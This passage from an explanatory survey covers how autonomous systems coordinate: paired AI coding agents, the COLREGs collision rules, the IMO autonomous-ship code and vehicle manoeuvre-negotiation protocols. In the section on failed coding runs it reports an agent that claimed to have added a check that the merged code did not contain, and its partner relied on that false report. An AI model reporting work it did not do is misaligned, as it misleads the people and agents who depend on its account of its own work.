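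The messages reduced the number of conflicting edits. With a standard merge and no further repair, pairs of GPT-5 agents succeeded on 20% of tasks with messages and 14% without. This advantage disappeared once the researchers applied their other merging methods, which fixed many of the same conflicts for the pairs that hadn't communicated.

Agents can avoid some conflicts and still produce broken code. In one case, two agents had to add different options to a function that groups items in a list. One option controlled whether "CA" and "ca" counted as the same value, which they were supposed to by default. The agents exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, mostly about which lines each would edit, but never confirmed the default. The second agent then added its own version of the option and reported the wrong setting. Khatua and colleagues note that a single message stating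 the correct default could have prevented the failure.

### Lost messages, broken promises and wrong expectations

Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failed runs by hand to find out why coordination had failed. In 26% of them, the agents did not exchange the information they needed. For example, one agent asked which of two approaches its partner preferred and never received an answer, so both continued on assumptions that might not match.

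Broken commitments accounted for another 32%. One agent promised to add a check at specific lines and later reported doing so, but the merged code didn't contain the check. Its partner had relied on the report because it couldn't access the first agent's copy of the code.

The largest group, 42%, involved wrong expectations about the partner. One agent would state clearly what it was doing, and the other would carry on as though that work did not exist. Khatua and colleagues suggest that training may contribute, because models learn to be wary of claims they cannot verify. This is sensible with a user who might be misleading them, but an agent working on a separate copy has to take its partner's word. They did not test this explanation.

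The highway simulation was designed to exclude all three problems. Its vehicles had accurate plans for the traffic around them, the other vehicles followed those plans, and every vehicle took them into account. The two studies differ too much to compare their success rates directly, but the contrast suggests that much of the benefit on the highway depended on conditions that a message format cannot guarantee.

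More recent work suggests that better organization can close the gap between pairs and single agents. *Relic* (2026) compared three arrangements of Claude Opus 4.6 agents on 47 CooperBench tasks. A single agent completed 26 tasks, a standard pair completed 13, and a pair using the Relic system, with no fixed leader, completed 28. The sample is small, but it shows that a pair can do at least as well as a single agent.

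### What makes an announcement useful

In CooperBench, agents that avoided conflicts tended to announce their plans early and precisely. When a pair's first turn included a plan, 29% of runs produced conflicts, compared with 52% otherwise. Agents in successful runs also mentioned more line numbers, 33 on average compared with 23. These are correlations, so the plans may not have caused all of the difference, but early planning was associated with fewer conflicts at seven of eight difficulty levels. Agents also need to be precise about the right details. The agents with the grouping function were very precise about line numbers but not about the default value.

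An announcement can help only if the other agent reads it before acting. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examined this with Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that resembled requests from separate developers. In 50 of the tasks, the two requests required incompatible changes to the same code, although a joint solution existed. A single agent that knew both requests completed 62% of these. Two agents working in parallel completed 16% when unaware of each other and only 20% with basic messaging.

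The agents had to check for messages themselves, and they did so mainly at the start and end of their work. They left about a third of the messages unread and read fewer than a quarter before making their first edit. The best messaging setup gave each agent its own inbox and told it to compare plans at set points. It achieved a 32% success rate but used almost twice as many tokens as two agents working without messages. Automatic delivery is not a complete solution either. CooperBench put every message into the recipient's next prompt, and success did not improve.

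Some agents never announce anything. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) studied agents that shared a store of information but were not told to coordinate. Differences between models came mainly from whether they wrote to the store, rather than whether they read it. It also mattered whether an agent checked the store again after its partner wrote to it.

Receivers also need a way to check announcements. On the road, other vehicles can compare a plan with what the sender does. If a car announces a speed of at least 29 m/s and then slows to 25 m/s, its beacons and a neighbor's radar will both reveal the change. Coding agents that work on separate copies of the code cannot observe each other in this way. Khatua and colleagues suggest that these agents could send each other the exact line that defines a function, agree on precise insertion points and test the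 combined code before declaring it safe.

Mediratta and colleagues found that access to another agent's work was more useful than messages about it. When the second agent started from the first agent's finished code, the pair completed 54% of the incompatible tasks. This cost about as much as working in parallel without messages, but the second agent had to wait for the first to finish.

Even a sincere promise may be too vague to prevent a conflict. On tasks with incompatible requests, Mediratta's agents still produced a merge conflict in 61% of the runs where they reached a concrete agreement. The agents often tried to keep the agreement, but both implemented the shared design in the same function, and their edits clashed over differences as small as variable names or quotation marks.

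A system can also enforce announcements. *Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026) requires each coding agent to declare its intended changes before making them. A control program then approves compatible plans, makes conflicting ones take turns and blocks undeclared edits. In a trial with six pairs of tasks, two pairs succeeded when agents worked in parallel without controls. All six succeeded under the strictest version, but it made every pair take turns. A more flexible version succeeded on only three. Nikolaev presents the trial as a check that the mechanism works, with too few cases to compare the methods.

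### When announced plans conflict

Announcing plans exposes a conflict but does not resolve it. Suppose both vehicles at the unmarked junction broadcast a plan to cross immediately. They collide if both keep to their plans, and both stop if each replans around the other. Once stopped, each receives the other's plan to wait, concludes that the way is clear, and plans to cross again. Two vehicles running the same software at the same pace could repeat this indefinitely unless chance or a rule makes them act differently.

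Mediratta and colleagues observed a similar problem in coding agents. Some pairs agreed on a correct design, but then each agent left the merging to the other, or both avoided the contested code.

The agents did much better when each knew the other's task and had instructions to solve both together, completing 56% of the incompatible tasks. In 85% of their conversations, they decided which agent would own the contested code. Those runs succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% when they named no owner. Agents may have named an owner more easily on easier tasks, so the decision may not explain the whole difference. In 15% of the runs, one agent implemented both requests and the other withdrew.

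## Fixed rules about who gives way

Coding agents did better when they agreed on who owned the contested code, but some pairs never reached an agreement. Ships' crews seldom need to negotiate, because the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs) set out in advance which ship keeps clear. The rules date from 1972 and apply to every vessel on the high seas and on connected waters that seagoing vessels can navigate. *Navigation Rules* (2026), from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), prints them beside a slightly different American version for inland waters.

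### From lookout to maneuver

Every vessel must keep a lookout by sight, hearing and all other available means. When another ship approaches, the crew must judge whether the two might collide. The main test is the compass bearing, which is the direction to the other ship. If the bearing stays roughly the same while the distance shrinks, the ships are on course to meet. The bearing of a very large ship, a tow or a ship at close range can change noticeably even though a risk remains. A crew in doubt must assume there is a risk.

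The crew then classifies the encounter. A ship is overtaking if it comes up on another from more than 22.5 degrees behind the other's beam (the line straight out to its side). The overtaking ship keeps clear. Two power-driven ships on opposite or nearly opposite courses are meeting head-on, and both turn to starboard (right). Most other encounters between power-driven ships are crossings. In a crossing, the ship that has the other on its starboard side is the give-way vessel, and the other is the stand-on vessel.

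Two crews might classify the same encounter differently if it lies near one of these boundaries. The rules therefore require a crew that is unsure whether it is overtaking, or whether a meeting is head-on, to assume so, which means that the unsure crew must act in both cases.

The give-way vessel must act early and substantially, and avoid crossing ahead of the other ship if it can. Any change of course or speed should be large enough for the other crew to notice by eye or on radar, and NOAA's text warns against a succession of small changes. The other crew can then tell from the maneuver that the give-way crew has accepted its role. The give-way crew must keep checking that the maneuver is working until the other ship is past and clear, and can slow down or stop if they need more time.

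These roles apply only when the ships can see each other, so in fog there is no stand-on vessel. If a crew detects another ship by radar alone and a close encounter is developing, the crew must take avoiding action and should generally not turn to port (left) if the other ship is ahead of their own ship's beam.

### A crossing in numbers

Suppose a ship is heading north at 12 knots. A second ship, 4 nautical miles to the east and 3 to the north, is heading west at 16 knots. The northbound ship has the other on its starboard side, so it must give way.

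Let **r** be the westbound ship's position relative to the northbound ship, and **v** its relative velocity. Here **r** = (4, 3) miles and **v** = (−16, −12) knots, with east and north as the positive directions. If neither ship changes course or speed, the time to the closest point of approach is

*t* = −(**r** · **v**) / |**v**|² = (64 + 36) / 400 = 0.25 hours,

and the distance at that time is |**r** + **v***t*| = 0. The ships will collide in 15 minutes. After six minutes the westbound ship will be 2.4 miles east and 1.8 miles north, which is closer but on exactly the same bearing.

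The following table applies the same formulas to several maneuvers. It treats the ships as points that turn instantly, so real ships would pass somewhat closer.

| Northbound ship (give-way) | Westbound ship (stand-on) | Closest approach |
|---|---|---|
| Holds course | Holds course | 0 |
| Turns 10° to starboard at 5 miles | Holds course | 0.3 miles |
| Turns 60° to starboard at 5 miles | Holds course | 2.0 miles |
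| Turns 60° to starboard 5 minutes before impact | Holds course | 0.7 miles |
| Turns 60° to starboard at 5 miles | Turns 40° to port at the same time | 0.1 miles |
| Turns 60° to starboard at 5 miles | Turns 40° to starboard at the same time | 3.7 miles |

A small turn adds little passing distance, and the other crew might not notice it. A late turn also adds less, because the passing distance shrinks in proportion to the distance between the ships when the turn begins.

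The fifth row shows why the stand-on vessel has to hold its course. Each crew turns to pass behind the other vessel. Either turn would be sensible if the other vessel held its course, but together they almost cancel out. The passing distance falls to about 185 meters, roughly the length of a large bulk carrier.

### The three stages of Rule 17

Holding course is dangerous if the give-way vessel never acts, so Rule 17 lets the stand-on vessel's duty change as the ships approach. *Rule 17*, an online guide to the regulation, sets out the stages:

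1. At first the stand-on vessel must keep its course and speed.
2. It may maneuver as soon as it becomes apparent that the other ship is not taking the action the rules require.
3. It must maneuver when the ships are so close that the give-way vessel can no longer prevent a collision by itself.

The second stage, when the stand-on vessel may act, begins somewhat earlier than it did under the rules before 1972 (U.S. Coast Guard, 1973).

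If circumstances allow, a power-driven stand-on vessel that acts in the second stage of a crossing should not turn to port for a ship on its own port side. FindLaw's *Action by stand-on vessel (Rule 17)* reproduces this restriction from the US inland rules, and the international rule is the same. In the table, the stand-on vessel's turn to starboard adds to the effect of the other ship's turn, even when both crews act at once. The give-way vessel must still keep clear in all three stages.

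On October 24, 2023, two ships failed to follow this sequence in the German Bight, off Germany's North Sea coast. The UK Marine Accident Investigation Branch's *Report on the investigation of the collision between the bulk carrier Polesie* (2026) describes the crossing. The *Polesie* was heading west at about 11 knots, and the smaller *Verity* north-northwest at about 8 knots. The *Verity* had to give way because the *Polesie* was on its starboard side. The *Verity* sank after the collision, and five of its seven crew died.

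The ships had plenty of time, since the *Verity* was already on the *Polesie*'s radar display 36 minutes before the collision and their courses were bringing them together at only about 10 knots. But the officers on watch on both ships were willing to pass inappropriately close given the room they had, and they acted late and too weakly for others to notice. The Maritime Education Podcast's *When Case Law Blurs Safety* attributes part of the confusion to the *Polesie*, which made small course changes to port instead of standing on. A shore traffic center called the *Verity* about five minutes before the collision, and told the *Polesie* to turn to starboard when the ships were less than half a mile apart. MAIB considered the second call counterproductive.

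The investigators concluded that the rules themselves did not need review. They had to reconstruct events from incomplete evidence because the *Verity* carried no voyage data recorder, its officer on watch had died, and important witnesses would not or could not add to their first accounts.

### Ranks, lights and whistles

Some vessels can't maneuver as freely as an ordinary ship, so the rules also rank vessels by type. A vessel generally keeps clear of every type above it in this table, except that the top two have equal rank.

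| Vessel | Distinguishing lights at night | Shapes by day |
|---|---|---|
| Not under command, for example after an engine failure | Two red lights, one above the other | Two balls |
| Restricted in its ability to maneuver, for example while laying cable | Red, white and red | Ball, diamond, ball |
| Engaged in fishing | Green over white if trawling, otherwise red over white | Two cones, point to point |
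| Under sail | Sidelights and stern light, but no white masthead light | None |
| Power-driven | White masthead light or lights, sidelights and stern light | None |

Deep-draft ships signal separately with three red lights or a cylinder, and most other vessels should avoid impeding them. The ranking has exceptions. A yacht overtaking a tanker must keep clear of it, and in a narrow channel, sailing and fishing boats must not impede a ship that cannot safely leave the channel. Fishing boats also get no priority if they are only trailing lines that do not restrict their movement.

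At night, ordinary running lights help crews work out their roles. A ship has a red light on its port side and a green one on its starboard side, each visible from straight ahead to 22.5 degrees behind the beam. A white stern light covers the rest. The 22.5-degree limit also separates crossing from overtaking, so a crew that sees only a stern light knows it is overtaking. In the worked example, the northbound crew sees the other ship's red light and must give way, while the westbound crew sees a green light and stands on.

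Ships in sight of each other announce maneuvers by whistle. One short blast means "I am turning to starboard", two mean "I am turning to port", and three mean that the engines are running astern. Five or more short, rapid blasts mean that the crew doesn't understand the other ship's intentions or doubts that it is doing enough to avoid a collision. Even a very large ship's whistle carries only about two nautical miles, so at a range of 5 miles the westbound crew would have to learn of the turn from the other ship's lights or radar track.

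The crews don't need to know each other's names or share a language to follow these rules, because both can work out the same roles from the positions of the ships and then watch what the other does. The main exception in the international rules is overtaking in a narrow channel when the ship ahead has to move over. The overtaking crew must then ask by whistle, and the crew ahead signals if it agrees.

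### Agreeing by radio to do something else

Some crews also use VHF (very high frequency) voice radio to negotiate how they will pass. The UK Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MGN 324 (M+F) Amendment 2* (2022) warns that investigators have found that such calls preceded a significant number of collisions. Crews can reach the wrong ship, misunderstand one another or waste time trying to make contact. Even if they avoid these problems, they may agree on a maneuver that breaks the rules.

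The guidance describes several cases:

- In a case published in 2002, two ships were approaching each other in fog. One crew called for a "red to red" passing, meaning port side to port side, and the other accepted. The caller's English was poor, and he had meant "green to green". Neither crew checked effectively what the other ship was doing, and they collided.
- In a case published in 2006, a crew agreed to pass starboard to starboard, but the person who accepted was on a different, unidentified ship. The agreement required a turn that the rules did not allow. The two ships that were actually meeting turned toward each other and collided.
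- In a case highlighted in 2014, a bulk carrier and a container ship collided in open sea with very little traffic around them. Their officers had relied entirely on the radio to negotiate a maneuver contrary to the rules. They did not speak English, the working language of both ships, so a relieving officer on one of them could not understand what they had agreed.

A judge in a 1995 collision case called attempts to agree by radio on how to pass "fraught with the danger of misunderstanding" and advised shipping companies to prohibit them. Transport Malta's *The use of VHF radio communication and AIS for collision avoidance* gives a similar warning. CHIRP, a confidential reporting program for mariners, is also concerned that officers who get used to bargaining may, over time, treat the rules as optional and apply them less confidently.

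These cases cannot show how risky radio calls are on average, because investigators study collisions and nobody counts the encounters that a call made safer. In the German Bight collision, by contrast, MAIB found that early use of the radio could have removed the ambiguity about what each ship was doing. The radio channel made this harder because ships on it could hear the traffic center but not each other.

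The 2006 case suggests how to reconcile these findings. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency notes that if the crew had agreed to a maneuver that followed the rules, the ships would have passed clear even though the crew was talking to the wrong ship. A call that confirms what the rules already require does little harm if it fails to reach the right ship. An agreement to depart from the rules is safe only if it is made with the right ship and both crews understand it the same way.

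On American inland waters, by contrast, crews use signals to propose and accept a way of passing. On certain rivers, a ship traveling downstream with the current has the right of way over one heading upstream, and must propose where and how they will pass.

### The rules as a specification for software

Much of the COLREGs is easy to program because software can use radar data to calculate bearings, closest approach and, in most cases, which ship must give way. It is harder to program the undefined terms that describe how well a ship must act, such as "ample time", "safe distance" and "good seamanship". Under Rule 2, a crew can also be at fault for neglecting any precaution required by "the ordinary practice of seamen", and immediate danger may justify departing from the rules, so a program can follow every specific instruction and still fail to meet the required standard.

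A programmer still has to choose numbers. In the worked example, a give-way ship programmed to turn 60 degrees and pass at least half a mile away can wait until 3.7 minutes before impact. To pass a full mile away, it must turn at least 7.4 minutes before. Suppose the stand-on ship runs another company's software, which is set to assume at six minutes that the other ship isn't going to act. The stand-on ship would then maneuver before a give-way ship with the half-mile setting had started its turn, although each program follows a defensible reading of the rules. This mismatch should do little harm if the stand-on ship turns to starboard, as Rule 17 favors.

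Porathe (2019), in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS) and the COLREGS*, asks whether regulators should put numbers on words such as "early" and "substantial". According to a summary, *MASS, the COLREGS, and Automation Transparency*, Porathe concludes that the law should stay qualitative while the algorithms become precise. Universal numbers are a problem because a suitable passing distance depends on the available room. The German Bight investigators criticized the passing distances because the ships had room for wider ones, but the same distances might have been acceptable in a narrow channel. Without shared numbers, however, ships from different manufacturers may wait different lengths of time, and other crews will have to allow for this.

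Some of the rules also assume human senses. Ships are "in sight" only when one can be observed visually from the other, which leaves open whether a camera counts. Marine Link points out that designers have to replace human senses and judgment with technology whose behavior the crews of other ships can understand and predict. *Challenges and Solutions to COLREGs on MASS Ethical Issues in Vessel Manoeuvring* reports that most academics think technology can meet the lookout requirement, but that applying both this rule and "good seamanship" to autonomous ships remains contentious.

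Hearing is a more immediate problem. According to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026), most autonomous navigation systems still cannot evaluate sound signals or radio calls. A crew that sounds five short blasts at such a ship may get no response, even if the ship's cameras and radar are working.

### When three ships meet

Rule 17 applies where "one of two vessels" has to keep clear, and the rules assign the other roles in pairs too, so the instructions can be contradictory when three ships meet. For example, if one ship is heading north while a second approaches from starboard and a third from port, the northbound ship must keep clear of the second but hold its course for the third.

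The roles can even form a circle. If three ships of equal speed start 3 nautical miles from the same point and head toward it from directions 120 degrees apart, each has one ship to starboard and another to port, so each is both a give-way and a stand-on vessel. This is the maritime version of the deadlock that Shoham and Tennenholtz found with four vehicles and a "give way to the right" rule.

Ships on open water can get out of this circle more easily than cars at a junction. If all three turn 30 degrees to starboard, they pass around the center as if on a roundabout and stay at least 2.6 miles apart. If one holds its course while the other two turn, it still passes 1.3 miles from each. The shared habit of turning to starboard works even where the roles contradict each other, but it would not help a ship with shallow water or a fourth vessel on its starboard side.

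The rules leave such cases largely to judgment. Rule 2 allows for special circumstances, and under Rule 8 a turn made to avoid one close encounter should not create another. A programmer could have the ship search for a maneuver that keeps it safely clear of every nearby vessel, but the rules do not specify which duty takes priority if there isn't one.

### Testing autonomous ships

The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, reports in *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026) that operators are successfully trialing a growing number of crewless and remotely operated ships. The Maritime Executive credits the *Zhi Fei* with the first fully autonomous end-to-end container voyage. A completed voyage shows that the ship avoided a collision, but not whether it gave way early, recognized its role correctly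 or relied on other crews to keep clear. To find out, testers need to score individual encounters, including ones in which the other ship breaks the rules.

Simulators let testers repeat dangerous encounters without risking a ship. BMT's *Maritime Autonomous Ship Systems* describes a guide that turns the COLREGs into functional requirements for autonomous vessels. Experts from the Royal Navy and the Maritime and Coastguard Agency reviewed the guide, and Britain's Naval Authority Group used the requirements to select the rules for certification tests in an independent simulated environment. Passing such a test would show that a system meets one organization's interpretation of the rules in the situations the testers thought to include.

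### The code for autonomous ships

In May 2026 the IMO adopted its first global safety code for autonomous ships, the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026). It covers cargo ships with autonomous or remotely operated functions, even if they also carry a crew. The code took effect on July 1, 2026, but is voluntary. The IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force on January 1, 2032. DNV, which certifies ships, notes in *IMO MSC 111* (2026) that 2032 is the earliest date and that the IMO may revisit it.

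The code does not change the collision rules (COLREGs). An autonomous ship should comply with them and has no "privilege over conventional ships". Its navigation system should act in good time, base its maneuvers on a risk assessment, and avoid creating another intolerable risk. The code sets no minimum passing distance, does not define "good seamanship", and contains no rule for encounters between three ships. It allows simulated tests, but these should not replace full-scale ones, and the test plan should consider incorrect and unexpected inputs.

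A human master remains responsible at all times. The master may work from a control center on shore unless there are people on board, in which case the master should be on board too. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one can be in charge at a time. Crew and remote operators should always be ready to take over, and should have enough time and information to understand the situation first. The override should be simple, work immediately and be independent of the system it controls. Ships usually have minutes to act, so a takeover is more realistic at sea than in a car, provided the system alerts the operator early. The ship should also keep records of its automated decisions for at least 30 days, which would give investigators a kind of evidence they lacked for the *Verity*.

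Working from a draft of the code, Friedman (2026) argued in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* that these requirements seem to contradict the definition of an autonomous ship, and questioned whether any function could be completely autonomous in practice. The final text keeps both the definition and the oversight requirements, which are compatible if "autonomous" means only that the system can decide without help under specified conditions while a person can still intervene. Under the code, how closely that person must watch depends largely on each ship's approved plan.

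### Should an autonomous ship identify itself?

The code does not require an autonomous ship to signal that it is autonomous. The ship should show its crew and the shore center who has control, and alert them if it leaves its normal operating limits and enters a "fallback state". But the code prescribes no special signal to nearby ships in either case. If the ship cannot maneuver in the fallback state, it would show this with the existing lights and shapes for a vessel not under command.

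Supporters of a special signal want other crews to know what kind of behavior to expect. Porathe asks whether autonomous ships need only follow the COLREGs or should also be marked. The proposals, as summarized, include an "A" on the ship's AIS symbol and a purple masthead light at night. Porathe also wants autonomous ships to share their planned routes and what they have detected, and to follow the rules consistently so that mariners can learn how they behave. One aim is to stop mariners from attributing human understanding to the system. A crew that knows it is facing software might act sooner instead of waiting for a radio reply. The COLREGs set a precedent by letting governments give warships and fishing fleets extra lights, as long as nobody can mistake them for other signals.

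The case against a special light for autonomous ships starts from the purpose of the rules, which is to let a crew predict a ship's behavior without knowing who is in control. The Nautical Institute (2018), a professional body for mariners, said that all vessels should comply with the COLREGs, whether autonomous or not. If they do, the light gives other crews no reason to maneuver differently, and some might wrongly assume that the ship has priority. Others might take the ship's turn because they know it will almost always yield, the same incentive as in the junction game.

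The signal's meaning is also unclear. The code covers both a crewed ship with one autonomous function and an uncrewed ship that steers itself, and either may change its mode of operation during a voyage. Another crew could not tell from a purple light whether anyone is watching or can hear their whistle. A signal meaning "this ship cannot hear whistles or answer the radio" would be more useful, because the other crew would know to rely on early, visible maneuvers. The existing signals for vessels with limited maneuverability also indicate what the vessel cannot do.

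## Agreeing on a maneuver by request and response

Right-of-way rules determine which vehicle must yield, but sometimes a car needs the vehicle with priority to yield instead. A car stuck behind a slow truck, for example, may need a vehicle in the next lane to brake and open a gap. Ships' crews who made similar arrangements by radio sometimes reached the wrong ship or misunderstood one another. A message standard can reduce both risks because each request identifies the vehicles involved and describes the maneuver in a fixed format.

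The US standard for agreeing on a maneuver by request and response is SAE J3186, SAE International's *Application Protocol and Requirements for Maneuver Sharing and Coordinating Service* (2023). It covers only agreements between vehicles.

### One lane change, step by step

Suppose a car has caught up with a truck and wants to move into the left lane, where another car is close behind. The standard calls the car that asks the host vehicle and its partner the remote vehicle. A lane change then goes through these steps:

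1. Both cars broadcast their planned paths. From these, the requesting car works out that it can't move over unless its partner slows down.
2. The requesting car sends a request that describes what each car should do and when.
3. The partner compares the request with its own plan and sends back a yes or a no.
4. After a yes, the requesting car sends a confirmation, which tells the partner that its answer arrived.
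5. The partner slows down, and the requesting car changes lanes once the gap is large enough.
6. Each car reports that it has finished its part. A car can also cancel partway through, for example because of a flat tire.

Monteuuis, Petit and colleagues (2022), in *V2X Misbehavior in Maneuver Sharing and Coordination Service*, examined the protocol shortly before its release and described the main message fields:

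| Field | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Maneuver ID | A number for this negotiation, since a vehicle can be in several at once |
| Destination IDs | Every vehicle in the negotiation, including any that don't have to move |
| Sub-maneuvers | One for each vehicle that moves, with its identity, current state and part in the maneuver |
| Target road resource | The piece of road that the vehicle will occupy |
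| Reason code | Part of the answer to a request |
| Execution status | Whether the sender has completed or canceled its part |

A request can define the piece of road by its position, by the vehicles around it, or by a planned path. Defining it by the surrounding vehicles suits a highway, where a gap between two cars moves with them.

A single refusal ends the negotiation, so maneuvers that involve several vehicles are hard to arrange. If each vehicle independently agrees 90% of the time, a request to four vehicles succeeds only 66% of the time. After a refusal, the ordinary traffic rules apply (ETSI, 2024). For example, a car that asked for room to pass a truck stays behind it and waits for a natural gap.

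Ambulances, police cars and other special vehicles use a separate protocol with no negotiation, so they don't have to wait for a unanimous yes.

### How long an agreement takes

J3186 leaves many details to the companies that implement it. In 2024, Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues at Miguel Hernández University in Elche, Spain, and Toyota built a version for simulations, described in *Towards effective V2X maneuver coordinations*. Each car repeated its request, response or confirmation every 100 milliseconds, and the cars had one second to finish negotiating. The request included the time by which the requesting car expected to have changed lanes, at most five seconds ahead. Both cars gave up if it hadn't changed lanes three seconds after that time, so an attempt could last up to eight seconds.

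If every message arrives, the cars can finish negotiating in a few tenths of a second. The one-second limit leaves time for about ten transmissions. If half of all messages failed independently, the chance of losing ten in a row would be about one in a thousand, but congestion can make consecutive losses more likely.

A longer time limit would tolerate more lost messages but give the traffic more time to change. For this reason, *Vehicular Cooperative Maneuvers* (Häfner, Ott and Schmitt, 2023) recommends keeping negotiations below one second. The Elche and Toyota team later reduced its limit to half a second.

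The partner only needs to brake gently. If it slows at 2 m/s² for one second, as in the team's 2025 simulations, and then holds its new speed, it will be 9 meters behind its planned position after five seconds and 15 meters behind after eight.

### When the last confirmation is lost

If the requesting car receives the partner's yes but none of its confirmations reach the partner, the partner stops waiting after one second and continues at its old speed. The requesting car's software still treats the maneuver as agreed and waits for a gap that the partner won't open.

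The partner could acknowledge the confirmation, but then it wouldn't know whether the acknowledgment had arrived. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem, after two armies that must attack together but can communicate only through messengers the enemy may capture.

No finite exchange of messages can guarantee that either both cars act or neither does if any message may fail to arrive. Suppose a protocol did guarantee this. Of all the exchanges in which both cars act, take one in which the fewest messages arrive. Now suppose that the last of those messages, and anything sent after it, had also failed to arrive. The sender of that last message would have received the same messages as before, so it would still act, and the guarantee would require the other car to act too. Both cars would then act after one fewer message had arrived, which contradicts the choice of exchange. The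 only exception is a protocol under which both cars may act without receiving any messages, which is not an agreement.

Engineers can still limit how long a misunderstanding lasts and how much harm it does. In the Elche and Toyota design, the request gives both cars the same deadlines, so neither waits indefinitely. Molina-Masegosa and colleagues also proposed that if a car receives an unrelated message from the other, it should assume the other has left the maneuver. A car that receives a coordination message would have to send its next message within 100 milliseconds, even if it had already dropped out. Otherwise, the other car might take up to a second to learn that it had left.

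The main safeguard is the requesting car's own sensors, which ETSI expects to confirm the gap before the car moves over, even if its partner has agreed. If the partner never slows down, the requesting car stays in its lane. If the partner slows down but the requesting car no longer needs the gap, the partner loses a few meters.

Sensors can show that a gap exists now, but not that it will stay open until the lane change is finished. Häfner and colleagues point out that a car can check another's promised actions only by projecting current observations into the future. The car changing lanes therefore still needs to be able to brake or turn back if the other car closes the gap.

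### Why agreed maneuvers fail

Lost messages caused almost none of the failures in the 2024 simulations. On a simulated highway like the one in its 2025 study, the team recorded the outcome of every attempted lane change:

| Outcome | 10 vehicles per km per lane | 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 62% | 55% | 43% | 27% |
| Partner busy with another maneuver | 9% | 8% | 14% | 25% |
| Agreement, but no lane change before the deadline | 26% | 33% | 38% | 43% |
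| Agreement, but a different lane change | 2% | 4% | 4% | 5% |
| Lost messages | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

Even when both cars had agreed to a maneuver, the success rate fell from 69% at the lowest density to 36% at the highest. Maneuvers usually failed because other vehicles braked or changed lanes in ways the requesting car had not predicted. In the team's 2025 simulations, sharing plans reduced this problem by improving forecasts.

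The figures for busy partners are harder to interpret because a car that had just been refused could immediately ask the same partner again, so one busy vehicle could produce many failed attempts. Molina-Masegosa and colleagues suggested that busy vehicles broadcast the time they expect to be free. They also warned that message losses could matter more on a channel crowded with beacons and other V2X traffic.

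When traffic disrupts a planned maneuver, the cars can save time by canceling it early. J3186 allows cancellation but describes it only in general terms. *When Cooperation Should End* (Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues, 2026) adds a simple rule that the requesting car cancels as soon as it no longer has a reason to change lanes. The car repeats the cancellation every 100 milliseconds until its partner responds or the deadline passes, and the partner stops making room.

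This halved the average time that cars spent on failed or canceled attempts. It also increased the number of successful lane changes, partly because cars in the simulation could not start a new maneuver within 500 meters of one already in progress. But the rule can take effect too soon, since the reason to change lanes may disappear for a moment and then return.

In *Multi-Target Maneuver Coordinations*, Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues (2026) let the requesting car consider vehicles farther back as partners if the nearest one couldn't make room. Cars completed more lane changes, with about the same success rate. The second vehicle back was the partner in 20–30% of the attempts, the third in about 0.5%, and the fourth in none, so most of the benefit comes from considering one more vehicle.

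There is less evidence from real cars. *Vehicle-to-Vehicle Negotiation Via Manoeuvre Coordination Messages for Cooperative Cut-in Scenarios* (Leiva Ricart and Domingo Mateu, 2026) reports a proving-ground test in which a prototype with an automated highway driving system received another car's request to cut in, slowed down and let that car merge. The test shows that the exchange can work with real radios and driving software, but a proving ground has little of the unpredictable traffic that caused most failures in the simulations.

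### Europe's unfinished standard

ETSI appears not to have published TS 103 561, its full specification for maneuver coordination. The draft had reached version 0.0.9 in January 2025, and Molina-Masegosa and colleagues still described standardization as under way in June 2026. The 2024 study is a technical report on what the specification might include.

Häfner and colleagues expect the European standard to differ from J3186 by letting vehicles agree implicitly. In ETSI's basic version, each car broadcasts its planned path. It can add a second path that it would prefer but that a vehicle with priority is blocking. If that vehicle changes its plan to make room, the change counts as a yes. An explicit yes or no is an optional extension.

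When two current plans conflict, the car with lower priority under the traffic rules must change its plan. This may not resolve the conflict if the cars disagree about what counts as one. For example, a merging car might accept a time to collision of less than a second, while the car already on the highway requires more. If the conflict persists, both cars must use a fallback, which is usually to slow down. This reduces the danger but may leave both waiting, as at the unmarked junction.

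Another extension would let a car attach a cost to each path, from −1 for the best possible outcome for the car to 1 for the greatest effort it would make for another vehicle. Each manufacturer would calculate costs differently, so two cars could give different values for the same inconvenience. A car could also exaggerate its costs to avoid helping.

Cars periodically change their identifiers to protect drivers' privacy. If a car does this during a maneuver, the car that agreed to help may no longer recognize it. ETSI suggests that cars might keep the same identifier until the maneuver is finished.

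### From agreement to instruction

The ETSI study uses SAE's four classes of cooperation. The first two are status-sharing and intent-sharing, which cover beacons and announced plans. In the third, agreement-seeking, vehicles can accept or decline a proposal. In the fourth, prescriptive cooperation, they normally have to comply. A proposal or instruction can come from another vehicle, roadside equipment or a central system, as in these examples:

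| Source | Agreement-seeking | Prescriptive |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | A car asks for a gap to change lanes | A police motorcyclist orders a car to stop |
| Roadside equipment | A roadside unit asks a car to let another turn left | A roadside unit clears a lane for emergency crews |
| Central system | A traffic center helps a line of cars start together at a green light | A supervisor takes remote control of a driverless car in trouble |

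Senders of prescriptive messages need special permission from an authority. Even then, the receiving car checks the message and remains responsible for its own movements. It can refuse if it has a good reason, such as evidence that the sender is misbehaving, and may have to record that reason for later inspection.

### Reserving space at an intersection

The computer scientists Kurt Dresner and Peter Stone proposed a more centralized system in which a computer, called the intersection manager, controls each intersection. An approaching car sends the manager its expected arrival time, speed, size and intended turn. The manager divides the intersection into small tiles and simulates the car's path across them. If every tile is free when the car needs it, the manager reserves them and sends a confirmation. Otherwise it rejects the request, and the car, which may not enter without a reservation,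 slows down and tries again.

A lost confirmation does little harm in this system. The manager has reserved the tiles for the car, but the car hasn't received permission, so it stops before the intersection and the tiles go unused. The cars also don't need to agree with one another, because each deals only with the manager.

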